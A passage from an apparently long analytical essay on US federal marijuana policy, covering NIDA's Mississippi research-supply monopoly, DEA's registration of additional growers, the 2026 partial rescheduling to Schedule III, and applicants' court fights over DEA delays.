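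Mugglehead's *Low THC weed led to poor results in major PTSD study* reports that Rick Doblin of MAPS, who coauthored the paper, suggested that poor marijuana might have caused the null result. The paper offers some support for this. Several veterans said that the smoke was harsher than they were used to, and Bonn-Miller and colleagues suspected that this was why people smoked less than expected. They also noted that NIDA supplied the whole plant, ground up, whereas shops sell the buds.

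Low potency is a weaker explanation. Each veteran could have smoked 37.8 grams over the three weeks, and even the heaviest-smoking group used less than 40 percent of that. Someone who wanted more THC could have smoked more, unless the harshness put them off.

A better supplier would not have solved some of the trial's problems. Nearly a quarter of the veterans still tested positive for THC when treatment began, and many had withdrawal symptoms, which marijuana may simply have relieved. Everyone who received a preparation with substantial THC guessed that it was active. The placebo group improved so much that, by the paper's estimate, a trial of a single preparation would need 479 people in each group to detect a difference. Bonn-Miller and colleagues concluded that the strong placebo response and the short treatment probably explained the result.

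A Canadian trial helps test the argument that the quality of NIDA's marijuana held back research. *A small clinical trial of vaporized cannabis for PTSD* (Walsh, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used a commercial variety, which should have avoided the complaints about NIDA's product. Only five people finished, too few to analyze the placebo effect.

### The case for the Mississippi supply

In Craker's case, DEA had answered its critics mainly by citing the size of the stock and researchers' reported satisfaction. By 2016 NIDA could also say it was meeting growing demand. It had increased production and added new strains in 2014, and Hellerman reports that it filled 23 requests in 2015 and 39 from ten researchers by mid-October 2016. In a 2016 letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, officials said the university had about 185 batches with varying levels of THC and CBD, which it could blend to reach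 the strength a researcher wanted. NIDA was also growing plants that it expected to be stronger.

These replies show that most approved researchers got some marijuana, but they give much less information about whether it was the right kind. Blending several varieties can match a THC percentage, but the result is not the same as any one of them. Sisley objected that blending made it harder to trace an effect to a particular plant.

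The large stock may have contributed to the quality problem, because some of it had been in the vault for years. Vergara's finding on cannabinol is consistent with long storage of NIDA's marijuana. DEA measured supply in kilograms, so old marijuana counted as much as fresh.

After it lost its monopoly, the University of Mississippi still promised "quality, contaminant-free cannabis" in *University Awarded New NIDA Contract* (2023), which announced a five-year contract and a first order worth $2 million. The contract made the university eligible for orders but did not guarantee any after the first.

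### More growers, and the end of NIDA's orders

DEA began to register additional growers in 2021, and seven were registered by March 2023. More companies have applied since. Martinelli (2026) reports in *DEA Considers Applications to Import Flowering Marijuana and Manufacture Pharmaceutical-Grade Cannabis* that Biopharmaceutical Research Company of Castroville, California, applied on July 14 to produce marijuana in bulk for research and to import marijuana flower. The import application suggests that at least one company sees demand for material that American growers do not offer.

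It is much harder to establish what the new growers have supplied. National quotas help little because they do not measure what reaches a laboratory. *DEA Adjusts Cannabis-Related And Psychedelic Drug Production Quotas For 2026* (Angell, 2026) reports that DEA adjusted some of the 2026 quotas for cannabis compounds in November. The number of registered growers is also weak evidence of better supply, because a grower can hold a registration for years without producing a variety that a researcher wants.

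The new growers also faced a hard market because NIDA was giving researchers marijuana for free. In 2025 NIDA stopped placing orders with the university, whose spokesman told Marijuana Moment that the agency had chosen not to award that year's order. In a response quoted in Filter's *NIDA Says It Halted Research-Cannabis Orders Due to DOGE Directive*, NIDA said it had issued no new orders for growing because a cost-cutting executive order had led the health department to review all its contracts. NIDA did not mention the quality of the marijuana or the arrival of other growers in that explanation.

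Several news outlets reported that the University of Mississippi had lost its contract, but NIDA said the contract would stay in force until 2028 and that approved researchers could still draw on its existing stock. Reports differ on what will happen after that. According to MJBizDaily's *Ole Miss loses federal contract to grow research-grade marijuana* (2025), the university does not intend to seek a renewal, but its spokesman said it "stands ready" to meet NIDA's future needs. The university has applied to stay registered as a grower. NIH is also paying its team to run a new resource center for cannabis researchers, according to CMCR (2025), a cannabis research center at the University of California, San Diego.

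*Cancellation of NIDA's free cannabis program at the University of Mississippi* (2025), a press release from the Maine cannabis company Maridose, warned that clinical trials might have to stop and that researchers would need to find other registered manufacturers. Companies that might replace NIDA's supply have an interest in calling its loss serious, but the concern is reasonable. A scientist whose grant assumed free marijuana must find money for it once NIDA's stock runs out or becomes too old to use. Having several growers can give her more choice, but they may still charge for what NIDA gave away.

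### One supplier, Schedule I or too little money

Researchers' complaints have at least three possible causes, which call for different remedies. A second grower would have helped Abrams and Chemic if it had been free to supply them without NIDA's consent, and it could also have offered fresher or stronger varieties. It would not have changed the requirements for FDA exemptions, DEA registrations or storage, which Schedule I and drug-approval law impose regardless of the number of growers.

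The gap between NIDA's marijuana and the marijuana sold in shops had two causes. The university, the sole supplier, was partly responsible because it could have grown stronger plants. Researchers also could not buy from the shops, because marijuana was in Schedule I and the shops had no federal registration. A second registered grower would have closed the gap only if it had chosen to grow what the shops sold.

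Money is the least discussed of the three. MAPS thought funding would be the main obstacle to Russo's study. Sisley's trial cost Colorado about $27,000 per veteran. At that rate, the 958-person trial that Bonn-Miller and colleagues described would cost about $26 million. This is a rough figure, since a large trial may cost less per person, but it is far more than a small nonprofit can easily raise. A pharmaceutical company might pay it if it expected to own a profitable product, which is harder with a plant that many people can grow. However, dependence on a single supplier can also discourage investment.

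Four changes in federal policy removed one obstacle at a time and left others in place. They offer a way to separate the causes.

| Date | What changed | What stayed | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Extra review ended | One grower, Schedule I | More privately funded studies |
| 2021 | DEA began registering other growers | Schedule I, NIDA's free supply | Studies using varieties that Mississippi did not grow |
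| 2025 | NIDA stopped ordering new crops | Schedule I, several growers | Trials that stop or shrink because of cost |
| April 2026 | State-licensed medical marijuana moved to Schedule III | Limited funding | Studies of products from state-licensed sellers |

NIDA's figures are the only ones so far for any of these dates. The number of requests it filled rose by about 70 percent from 2015 to the first nine and a half months of 2016, after the review ended. That fits the view that the review had held studies back, but public interest was also rising and NIDA had recently widened the range it offered. The effects of later changes are harder to interpret because the changes came close together. Congress eased the rules for marijuana researchers in 2022, a year after DEA began registering growers, and for many Schedule I researchers in 2025, the year NIDA stopped ordering.

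Other drugs would make a better comparison. The ACLU's *DEA Judge Calls for Government to End Obstruction of Medical Marijuana Research* describes marijuana as the only Schedule I drug that DEA had barred private laboratories from producing for research. The ACLU represented Craker, but its description could be used to test what delayed marijuana studies. The supply arrangement would be the likelier cause if studies of psychedelics in Schedule I moved from application to first patient much faster than marijuana studies with similar funding, and Schedule I itself would be if they were just as slow.

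NIDA's files could settle more of this question, since they should show what each researcher asked for, what NIDA sent, how long each approval took and, if NIDA refused, why. Researchers could test whether the product affected results by running one trial in which some patients receive NIDA's marijuana and others receive a fresh commercial variety with the same THC content.

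## Whether the ban held outside the registered system

Very little marijuana seems to have leaked from the university's registered garden in Mississippi. But nearly all the marijuana that Americans used came from growers who never registered with DEA, at first illegal growers and later also state-licensed businesses.

### Leakage from registered sites

Registrants must report thefts and significant losses to DEA, but published decisions contain only scattered evidence about diversion. None of the rulings in Craker's case rested on a theft from the university, which had been growing marijuana for about forty years when DEA refused him. Leonhart cited no diversion by registered makers, and in *Penick* the appeals court accepted that there was no significant diversion at the bulk manufacturing level. These decisions suggest a good record, though court papers might not mention small losses.

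The size of the crop also limited the harm a leak could have done. In 2019 the university could grow up to 2,000 kilograms for NIDA. The government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health found that about 62 million people used marijuana in 2022. A full 2,000-kilogram crop divided equally among them would come to about 32 milligrams each, roughly a tenth of a joint.

Researchers hold much less marijuana than growers, so their supply matters even less to the illegal market. This is not true of every Schedule I drug. A gram of LSD contains about 10,000 doses, so a single laboratory theft could supply a small city's users for some time.

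Diversion has been a bigger problem among drugs that doctors can prescribe. *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design* (Lawrence and Pozen, 2026) traces part of the problem to the original Act, which gave the Justice Department no power to refuse registration to a state-licensed doctor. By 1978 it was clear that some doctors were dispensing controlled drugs for profit to patients who did not need them. Congress allowed refusals in limited circumstances in 1984, and they remain very rare.

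Schedule I probably has a better record largely because it has no prescribers or pharmacies. A system with one grower and a few hundred researchers is easier to watch than one with two million registrants. But the comparison gives little evidence about whether DEA could have supervised two growers, or fifteen, as well as it supervised one.

### Production outside the system

Police made more than eight million marijuana arrests in the 2000s, according to Pozen's earlier research. Marijuana was still the country's most widely used federally illegal drug in 2022. About half of the users in that year's survey took it on fewer than five days a month, and 30 percent took it on at least 20. Nobody counts illegal sales directly, so the size of the illegal market is uncertain, but it was plainly many thousands of times larger than the research supply.

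State-licensed marijuana sales began as an exception to state law and did not change the federal ban. California's voters legalized medical use in 1996. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could ban marijuana even where a state allowed patients to grow their own, so a state license gave no protection against prosecution under section 401.

Two other decisions helped states continue their medical marijuana programs. Doctors could not prescribe a Schedule I drug, so state programs asked them to recommend it instead. In *Conant v. Walters* (2002), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped DEA from threatening doctors' registrations over such recommendations. Since December 2014 Congress has also barred the Justice Department from spending money to prevent states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws.

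By October 2026, 40 states had medical marijuana programs, and two dozen states and Washington, D.C., had authorized recreational use by adults, according to *DEA approvals could bring big tax benefits for medical marijuana businesses* (Johnson, Associated Press, 2026). Another eight allowed only products low in THC or containing CBD. Idaho and Kansas were the only states that banned marijuana outright. Trade estimates put licensed sales at around $30 billion in 2024, while NIDA's five-year contract with the university was worth at most $69 million.

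State marijuana markets were outside the federal system, but the states had in effect built closed systems like DEA's, with far more licensees. The Justice Department described the states' controls in its April 2026 order, which is attached to Smart Approaches to Marijuana's *Petition for Review* (2026), a court challenge by a group that opposes loosening the law. State agencies license and inspect growers, manufacturers and sellers, and require records of plant counts, harvests, inventory and sales. Medical programs sell only to registered patients or their caregivers.

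The federal ban still had effects in these states. Businesses that sold marijuana could not deduct ordinary expenses such as rent and advertising on their federal taxes, because they were dealing in a Schedule I drug. Johnson reports that many found this financially crippling. Registered researchers still could not buy from the shops. The ban affected people with a federal registration, grant or tax return to protect much more than it affected people who only bought the drug.

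### The defense of the ban

The survey figures show that many people broke the law, but not how many more would have used marijuana if it had been legal. A ban keeps out advertising and chain stores, and it raises prices because sellers charge more to cover the risk of arrest. Drinking fell during alcohol Prohibition, especially in the early years, even though bootleggers prospered. Defenders of the marijuana ban can reasonably claim a similar effect.

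Smart Approaches to Marijuana calls itself a bipartisan alliance with a "health-first approach". Its main public argument is that a legal industry, like the tobacco industry before it, will earn most of its money from heavy users and sell them ever stronger products. These heavy users are the 30 percent of users who take marijuana on at least 20 days a month.

DEA has usually defended Schedule I on narrower grounds. For decades it held that marijuana had a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, so the statute kept it in Schedule I whether or not the ban was working. DEA also relied on the Single Convention.

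In August 2023, the health department disagreed with DEA's assessment of the risks. It found that on measures such as overdose deaths, emergency visits and hospital stays, marijuana ranked at or near the bottom of the drugs it compared, while heroin, oxycodone and cocaine were usually near the top. The department cautioned that the rankings are hard to interpret because different groups of people use each drug. Its data did include people who used very strong marijuana products.

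These findings undercut the claim that marijuana belongs in the same schedule as heroin. They are much weaker evidence against the argument about commerce, because a drug can cause few deaths and still harm many daily users.

### Why bans can backfire

Lawrence and Pozen argue that most attempts to ban psychoactive drugs are bound to backfire, because demand is inelastic and bans create crime and make drug use more harmful.

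Demand is inelastic when buyers cut their purchases by a smaller proportion than the price rises. Suppose enforcement raises the price of a drug by 20 percent and people buy 10 percent less. Illegal sellers then take in 8 percent more money (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). Some of that money only covers the extra risks they run, so their profits may not grow as fast as their revenue. Buyers also lose the protections of a legal market, such as accurate labels and tests for mold, and sellers who cannot sue each other may settle disputes by force.

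In this example, the ban still reduces use by 10 percent, so inelastic demand alone does not make a ban counterproductive. A ban is counterproductive only if the harm it causes, including arrests, outweighs the harm it prevents by reducing use. For marijuana the critics have a good case, given millions of arrests and a low risk of fatal overdose. The balance could be different for a drug that kills many of its users.

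Lawrence and Pozen also point out that more than a million Americans died of overdoses in the Act's first half century. That figure is weak evidence against Schedule I, because opioids account for most of the deaths and the epidemic began with painkillers that registered companies sold through lawful channels. They use Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, to illustrate what they call the "pharma problem", the strong incentive for drug companies to manipulate markets and exploit consumers.

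The two sides are therefore closer on commerce than they first appear. Lawrence, who advised DEA in 2022 and 2023, and Pozen do not want an open market. They would keep the schedules but end DEA's power to place drugs in them. They would also add schedules that permit nonmedical use under controls, and restrict manufacturers' lobbying and advertising. Their third concern, the "pluralism problem", is that experts can estimate a drug's risks but cannot settle how much pleasure, freedom or addiction should count. They want a wider range of people, including those who use the drugs, to take part in scheduling decisions.

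### The evidence trap

A drug needs an accepted medical use to leave Schedule I by the ordinary route. From 1992, the DEA applied a five-part test for this, which a federal appeals court upheld in 1994. One part required adequate and well-controlled studies showing that the drug worked.

Researchers who wanted to study a Schedule I drug had to get through the registration process, and those studying marijuana also depended on a single supplier. Marijuana stayed in Schedule I because there were too few good trials, a shortage caused partly by its Schedule I status. In August 2016, DEA rejected two petitions to reschedule marijuana, citing the lack of adequate studies. It promised to register more growers the same month.

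Defenders of the system reply that drugs can leave Schedule I because it permits research, and that some have. Two medicines containing THC, Marinol and Syndros, are in less restrictive schedules. In September 2018, DEA put FDA-approved medicines made from cannabis-derived CBD, with no more than 0.1 percent THC, in Schedule V.

These examples show that a company with enough money can take a defined medicine through the process. They are much weaker evidence on whether the American research exception worked for marijuana, because neither company had to rely on Mississippi for its product. The THC in Marinol is synthetic, and the first CBD medicine, Epidiolex, came from plants that GW Pharmaceuticals grew in Britain. The rescheduling also covered only the approved medicines, and the plant stayed in Schedule I.

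Marijuana met the federal test for accepted medical use when the government changed the test. In its 2023 evaluation, the health department asked whether licensed practitioners had widespread experience with medical marijuana under state programs, and whether credible scientific evidence supported at least one use. It counted more than 30,000 practitioners authorized to recommend marijuana to more than six million registered patients, and found some credible support for treating pain, nausea and loss of appetite. Fonzone's 2024 opinion concluded that DEA's earlier five-part test was too narrow.

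The states' programs, which were illegal under federal law, produced much of the evidence for relaxing that law. Opponents can fairly object that a drug's popularity with patients and doctors doesn't show that it works. The health department required credible scientific support, which partly answers the objection, but this standard is lower than the one the FDA applies to new medicines.

### The April 2026 order

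On December 18, 2025, President Trump directed the Attorney General to finish moving marijuana to Schedule III as quickly as the law allowed. Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, issued an order as a first step, and it took effect on April 28, 2026. The Justice Department said the order recognized "the longstanding regulation of medical marijuana by state governments."

Blanche relaxed the rules under a provision for drugs that a treaty requires the United States to control. The provision lets the Attorney General choose the schedule "most appropriate" to carry out the treaty, without the usual findings or a hearing. DEA had cited the same treaty, the Single Convention, when it refused Craker.

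The order divided marijuana by its legal status instead of its chemistry:

| Type of marijuana | Schedule after the order | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| FDA-approved medicines made from marijuana | III | Doctors may prescribe them |
| Marijuana under a state medical license | III | Licensees can use a faster DEA registration process |
| Marijuana under a state recreational license | I | Sellers still face federal prosecution and tax penalties |
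| Bulk marijuana outside these categories, including research crops | I | Quotas and the crop purchase rules still apply |
| Synthetic THC outside approved medicines | I | The health department evaluated only marijuana from the plant |

Blanche gave treaty reasons for leaving the rest of marijuana in Schedule I. The Single Convention allows only medical and scientific use, and the Schedule I quotas help the country meet its duty to prevent overproduction. But the health department's findings about abuse and dependence apply equally to the same plant sold in a recreational shop.

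Smart Approaches to Marijuana and the National Drug and Alcohol Screening Association, which represents the drug-testing industry, challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Washington on May 4. They argued that Blanche had exceeded his authority and skipped the required rulemaking procedures. A 1977 decision by the same court may help them, because it held that DEA must sometimes ask the health department for an evaluation even when it uses the treaty provision.

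Blanche answered that the 1977 court had relied on legislative history over the plain text, and that the health department's 2023 evaluation met the requirement anyway. The second answer is stronger, but the department had recommended Schedule III for marijuana as a whole. It had not considered whether the same plant should be in different schedules depending on a state license.

The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the Justice Department's cannabis rescheduling order while the case continued (Law360, *DC Circ. Declines To Halt DOJ's Cannabis Rescheduling*). Opponents were still filing briefs in late November (Angell 2026, *Court blocks DEA medical cannabis restrictions*).

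The hearing on moving the rest of marijuana to Schedule III was a separate proceeding. DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* page lists transcripts for eleven days of hearings and an order for written arguments to follow. By the end of October the department had not extended Schedule III to recreational marijuana.

### Approvals and refusals

On October 30, DEA registered about 900 dispensaries, all in Texas, Florida, Virginia, West Virginia, Alabama, Mississippi or South Dakota. Nearly 7,000 other businesses were still waiting, so DEA had approved about one applicant in nine.

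DEA also began turning down marijuana businesses. In *DEA Refuses To Approve Marijuana Businesses*, Angell (2026) cited an order to a Minnesota company and reported that DEA would not approve applicants in states that allow a business to hold both medical and recreational licenses. By November 11, DEA had turned down applicants in at least six states and Washington, D.C., according to *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections* (Angell, 2026).

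The refusals probably follow from the April order's split of marijuana between Schedule I and Schedule III. A shop that sells to both patients and recreational customers handles a Schedule III drug and a Schedule I drug, even if both came from the same plant. Many states have merged medical and recreational sales, and the two dozen with recreational markets make up about three-fifths of the states with medical programs. The law firm Saul Ewing's client alert *DEA Reschedules FDA-Approved Marijuana Products and State-Licensed Medical Marijuana to Schedule III* had warned that businesses with both licenses would have the hardest time complying.

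DEA also told registrants and applicants to "establish compliant supply chains" by November 29 (Roberts, 2026, *First DEA medical marijuana registrations issued*). Under the Act's closed system, a registered dispensary would ordinarily have to buy from registered suppliers, so registering only some of a state's growers and shops would split its market in two. Gillian Schauer of the Cannabis Regulators Association warned that many states would not have enough businesses to sustain either market (Schauer, 2026, *DEA's Approach To Marijuana Rescheduling Is Creating Deep Uncertainty*). The association represents the state regulators who would have to manage the split. They have a stake in the state systems, but they also know how those supply chains work.

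Three marijuana companies sued over the restrictions in November (Angell, 2026, *Medical Marijuana Companies Sue DEA In Federal Court Over Restrictions*). A Pennsylvania company then filed the third lawsuit on November 23, calling the rules "procedurally invalid" (Angell, 2026, *DEA's Medical Marijuana Business Restrictions Under Rescheduling*). DEA replied that its guidance had "changed nothing", which the companies disputed in briefs (Angell, 2026, *Marijuana Companies File New Briefs In Challenges To DEA's Rescheduling Restrictions*).

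Three Republican-led states sided with the companies and told the court that the restrictions would harm state programs and patients, as Angell (2026) reported in *GOP-Led States Take Marijuana Businesses' Side In Legal Challenge*.

On November 25 the court temporarily blocked DEA from enforcing the new restrictions, according to *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules* (Angell, 2026). *Court Pauses DEA's November 29 Deadline* (Gilmore, 2026), a California lawyer's note to marijuana businesses, explains that the pause lifted the deadline for businesses that had applied on time but left in place DEA's orders to show cause against businesses it had already moved to refuse. In early December an Ohio industry group advised its members to withdraw their applications, according to *Marijuana Businesses Should Withdraw Applications For Federal Registration Due To DEA Rules* (Angell, 2026).

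Registration offered large tax savings and protection from federal prosecution. But after the advice in Ohio, some businesses had reason to think that applying was riskier than continuing under a state license alone, as they had done for years.

### Change from outside the Act

Marijuana could lawfully leave Schedule I through a petition to DEA, an FDA-approved medicine, or an act of Congress, among other routes, but none of these got the plant off the schedule. Voters and state legislatures created markets in defiance of the ban, and the health department counted the patients in those markets as evidence. The President and the Attorney General then changed the plant's status for businesses the states had already licensed.

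The research monopoly is a poor explanation for the state markets, because California legalized medical marijuana five years before Craker applied to become the second grower. A second grower might have brought an FDA-approved marijuana medicine closer, but patients in California had not waited for one. The monopoly better explains why the federal government had so little evidence of its own when it had to decide what to do about the state markets.

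Narrow exceptions cannot be the whole explanation either. Heroin and LSD were subject to the same research rules, and no state has licensed shops to sell them. Marijuana had many more users, who were voters, and it was easy to grow. The federal government also depends on state and local police for most drug arrests, so it could not easily enforce a ban that most states had abandoned. Oregon and Colorado voters have approved psilocybin for supervised use, which suggests that the same thing can happen on a smaller scale to another Schedule I drug that many people believe has medical value.

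Governments enforced the marijuana ban heavily for decades before most states legalized the drug, but this did not stop tens of millions of people from using it. Supporters of the ban can still argue, with some support from the history, that it failed because governments stopped enforcing it and that better exceptions would not have saved it.

The change is also less secure because of how it was made. Blanche's order relies on a treaty provision that lets an Attorney General choose a schedule with few procedural limits, and a later Attorney General could try to use the same provision to move medical marijuana back. The appeals court could also set the order aside. An act of Congress would be harder to undo, but Congress has left marijuana in Schedule I since 1970.

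## Whether an ignored applicant can force a decision

An applicant whom DEA ignores can go to court. Craker and the Scottsdale Research Institute both did, and each time DEA took the next procedural step before a judge had ruled on the delay. No court in either case ordered DEA to decide an application. Scottsdale eventually became a registered grower, but so did companies that had taken no part in its suit.

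Silence leaves an applicant in a weaker legal position than refusal does. Before DEA refuses an application, it must serve an order to show cause and offer a hearing, and an applicant who loses can appeal the final decision to a federal appeals court, as Craker did in his first case. An applicant who hears nothing has no decision to appeal and can only ask a court to make the agency act. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, courts can compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed". They can also issue a writ of mandamus, an order that an official carry out a legal duty. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court explained that if the law leaves a decision to the agency's judgment, a court can tell the agency to decide but cannot tell it what to decide.

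### The 2016 invitation

DEA's policy statement *Applications To Become Registered Under the Controlled Substances Act To Manufacture Marijuana* (August 12, 2016) invited new growers to apply. DEA explained that a single grower had been enough while few researchers wanted marijuana. Scientists now wanted extracts with particular levels of CBD and other compounds, and DEA had concluded that more growers were the best way to supply them. It also conceded that the old system gave companies "no clear legal pathway" to produce marijuana for product development. Craker had made much the same complaint in his first case.

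DEA cautioned that funding might affect marijuana research more than supply does. After California set aside $9 million for marijuana studies in 1999, DEA received applications connected with at least 17 state-sponsored studies over five years and granted them all, but the studies apparently ended when the money ran out.

In its invitation, DEA said it would register only as many growers as it thought researchers needed, and each applicant would have to explain in writing how it would add to the supply. DEA promised applicants due process, meaning an order to show cause and the chance of a hearing before it refused them. It set no deadline for decisions, and it described the statement as general policy that bound nobody.

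### Three years of silence

The first application under the new policy arrived 18 days later, from a Texas company called Hemp CBD. Scottsdale, which wanted to grow marijuana for its own research on veterans, applied on October 1, 2016, and answered DEA's questions on January 24, 2017. Craker applied again that February through the University of Massachusetts. He didn't learn that DEA had his application until August, after Senator Elizabeth Warren intervened.

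By May 2019 DEA had 33 applications and had decided none. One, from a pharmacist in Visalia, California, dated from July 2014, two years before the invitation. Demand was growing. DEA reported that the number of people registered to study marijuana, its extracts or THC had risen from 384 in January 2017 to 542 in January 2019.

The applicants did not know that the Justice Department had stopped the program. *Petitioners' Opening Brief* (Zorn, Pennington and colleagues, 2021), written by their lawyers, says that Attorney General Jeff Sessions ordered DEA to halt it soon after President Trump took office in 2017, while the department reviewed whether the program complied with the Single Convention. Sessions later referred the question to the Office of Legal Counsel, which concluded in June 2018 that the 2016 policy violated the treaty. The department kept the opinion secret. The brief is an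 advocate's account, but the government's filings confirm that a review took place, and the appeals court later accepted that the applicants had not known about the opinion.

Congress could not get an explanation either. Between April 2018 and May 2019, members of both parties wrote to federal officials about the delay. Some had heard rumors of a legal problem and asked the department to share its analysis. According to Zorn and colleagues, nobody answered the letters. In testimony to Congress, the department said that it was "moving forward" and would add suppliers "fairly soon".

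### Scottsdale's petition for an order

On June 6, 2019, Scottsdale asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, for a writ of mandamus. It relied on the 2015 law that sets deadlines for applications to make a drug solely for a clinical trial. As Reason's *Federal Court Demands Answers From DEA on Stonewalled Research Cannabis Applications* explains, Scottsdale argued that DEA should have published notice of its application within 90 days of accepting it, but more than two and a half years had passed.

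Scottsdale asked only that DEA publish the notice, which opens the period for comments and objections and does not commit the agency to anything. This narrow request was easier to win because publishing a notice by a fixed date requires no judgment about whether the applicant deserves a registration. It was also easier for DEA to satisfy without deciding on the application.

The court ordered DEA to respond by August 28. JD Supra's *DC Circuit Denies Petition for Mandamus* describes this as an order to explain why DEA allowed only one site to grow marijuana, but the petition concerned only the missing notice.

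On August 27, the day before its answer was due, DEA published notice of Scottsdale's application and 32 others (DEA, *Bulk Manufacturer of Controlled Substances Applications*, 2019). The government's lawyers then told the court that the case was moot, meaning the court had nothing left to order (Hunt, Stern and Aguilar, *Response to Mandamus Petition*, 2019). They did not defend the delay or dispute that the 90-day deadline applied to Scottsdale, but they warned that DEA was about to propose new rules, which might affect how the agency treated the application.

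The first notice left out some of the drugs that applicants wanted to make, so DEA published a correction on October 11. A week later, the D.C. Circuit denied the petition in a short unsigned order, *In re Scottsdale Research Institute, LLC* (2019).

Courts sometimes refuse to dismiss a case when a defendant stops its illegal conduct only after being sued, since it could start again once the case is over. The judges declined to apply that exception because they thought DEA had given Scottsdale what it asked for. This is reasonable as far as the notice goes, since DEA could hardly withhold a notice it had already published.

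Scottsdale also asked the court to keep the case open and make sure DEA met its later deadlines. The judges refused, finding that Scottsdale had not shown a "history of chronic delay", repeated failure by DEA to meet its own projections, or bad faith. They left Scottsdale free to come back "in the event of significant delay".

If the 2015 law applied, DEA had 90 days from the end of the comment period on October 28, 2019, to register Scottsdale or serve an order to show cause. That period ended in January 2020, and DEA granted the registration about 20 months later, on September 22, 2021. It cited another Scottsdale notice, from February 24, 2020, which suggests that Scottsdale had changed or refiled its application. Counting from that notice and allowing the usual 60 days for comments, DEA was still 14 months late.

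If Scottsdale had gone back to court, DEA might have been able to argue that the 2015 law's deadlines did not apply. DEA's notice described the 33 applicants as planning to supply registered researchers and develop products, which may go beyond the clinical trials that the law covers. The court never decided whether the deadlines applied because the government had not raised the issue in 2019. Most of the other applicants wanted to sell to researchers generally, so they would have had a harder time using the law than Scottsdale.

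### The records suit

DEA proposed its new rules on March 23, 2020, and gave the public until May 22 to comment. It wrote that the Justice Department had advised it to change its practices to comply with the law. It did not publish the advice, so Scottsdale could not easily dispute the legal reasoning.

In April, Scottsdale sued in federal court in Arizona under a provision of the Freedom of Information Act that requires agencies to publish certain documents, including some legal interpretations they have adopted, without waiting for a request. The department settled and put the 2018 opinion online on April 29, nearly two years after the Office of Legal Counsel signed it.

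The applicants could finally see that the obstacle was the treaty, not a fault in their applications. With a little over three weeks left to comment, Scottsdale and a group affiliated with Craker both raised issues about the opinion.

Winning the records suit weakened Craker and Scottsdale's later challenge to the final rule by making it harder to claim that secrecy had harmed them. In *Craker v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration*, Kayatta (2022) rejected their complaint about the missing opinion, noting that it had become public during the comment period and that both had been able to respond to it.

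The same ruling also shows that an agency can leave an application undecided, change the requirements, and hold the applicant to the new ones. Craker complained that the new rule had turned his application from "complete" to "incomplete" by requiring another form. Kayatta saw no legal problem, because Craker had shown no harm beyond having to file the form.

### DEA's reasons for the delay

DEA gave its reasons in the August 2019 notice. It said it had never received so many applications of this kind and needed to adjust its procedures to judge them fairly. The Justice Department had been reviewing whether the program complied with the law and the treaty. DEA also intended to write new regulations before deciding any of the applications.

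The number of applicants is the weakest of these explanations. Thirty-three applications are few for an agency of DEA's size, even if each needs a site visit and a background check. DEA believed it could register only as many applicants as researchers needed, so it had to compare them with one another. That would explain a slow decision, but DEA could have published the notices before comparing anyone.

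The treaty review explains more of the delay. If the Office of Legal Counsel was right, DEA could not lawfully register anyone under the 2016 policy, and approving growers quickly would have invited a challenge. But the review had reached its conclusion by June 2018, and DEA did not send a draft rule to the White House budget office until August 22, 2019, more than 14 months later. The government did not explain that gap in its notices or its 2019 court filings. The review did not require secrecy, so DEA could have told applicants in 2018 that it needed new rules. They could then have decided whether to keep paying for land, staff and security.

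Writing the rule took another 16 months, from the August 2019 draft to the final version in December 2020, which is not unusual for a federal regulation with public comment. DEA then moved faster. The Weed Blog (2021) named Scottsdale, Biopharmaceutical Research Company and Groff NA Hemplex among the applicants that had draft agreements by May 2021. All three became registered growers.

Groff was not among the 33 applicants in the 2019 notice. DEA gave notice of Groff's application in 2020 (*Bulk Manufacturer of Controlled Substances Application*), and by October 2021 it described the company as authorized to grow marijuana and sell it to registered researchers (DEA, 2021). Groff waited less than the others largely because it applied when the treaty review was nearly over.

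### MMJ's application

MMJ BioPharma Cultivation applied on December 27, 2018, to grow marijuana for medicines to treat Huntington's disease and multiple sclerosis. Much of the coverage of its case consists of the company's own press releases. A better source is a declaration by its chief executive, Duane Boise, which accompanies the June 2026 *Joint Motion of NDASA, MMJ International Holdings, Inc* (Kenneally, Mighell and colleagues, 2026). Boise has an interest in the outcome, but he made the statement under penalty of perjury and gives specific dates.

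According to Boise, DEA began its investigation in June 2021, two and a half years after the application. Its staff made what he called a final site visit to the company's building in Westerly, Rhode Island, that October, then returned a year later and asked for more information. DEA had meanwhile registered a sister company to test marijuana in its laboratory and allowed MMJ to import cannabis material from Canada, so it evidently trusted the group with some Schedule I work.

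DEA eventually served MMJ with an order to show cause, and the case went to one of the agency's administrative law judges, who issued a recommended decision in 2025 without holding a hearing. Judges can do this when they find no dispute about the facts that matter, so an applicant who requests a hearing may not get to present witnesses. The Administrator had still not made the final decision when Boise signed his declaration, more than seven years after MMJ applied.

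The wait also kept MMJ from competing for a government contract. In October 2022, MMJ answered NIDA's request for proposals to produce research marijuana. NIDA dropped its proposal the next month because MMJ could not show a final DEA registration, so the pending application had the same effect on its bid as a refusal.

The FDA also put MMJ's proposed multiple sclerosis trial on hold in February 2025, over questions about the clinical plan and the manufacturing of the drug. MMJ has since responded. A DEA registration would have let MMJ grow the plant, but not start the trial while the hold was in force.

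Boise also wrote that the 2020 rule limited the program to fifteen applicants, but fifteen was only a figure in DEA's cost estimate.

MMJ has also challenged the constitutionality of DEA's administrative law judges. An agency can remove these judges only for good cause, as determined by a separate board whose members have had similar protection. MMJ argues that this leaves the President with too little control over officials who exercise executive power. In February 2025, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer defend these layers of protection.

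Even a complete victory might not help MMJ much. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that unlawful protection from removal does not automatically void an official's actions. The challenger must show that the protection caused it harm. If MMJ showed that, it could expect a new proceeding before a different judge, or before the Administrator directly, and would still have to prove that its registration served the public interest. As of June 2026, the challenge had not led to a final decision on MMJ's application.

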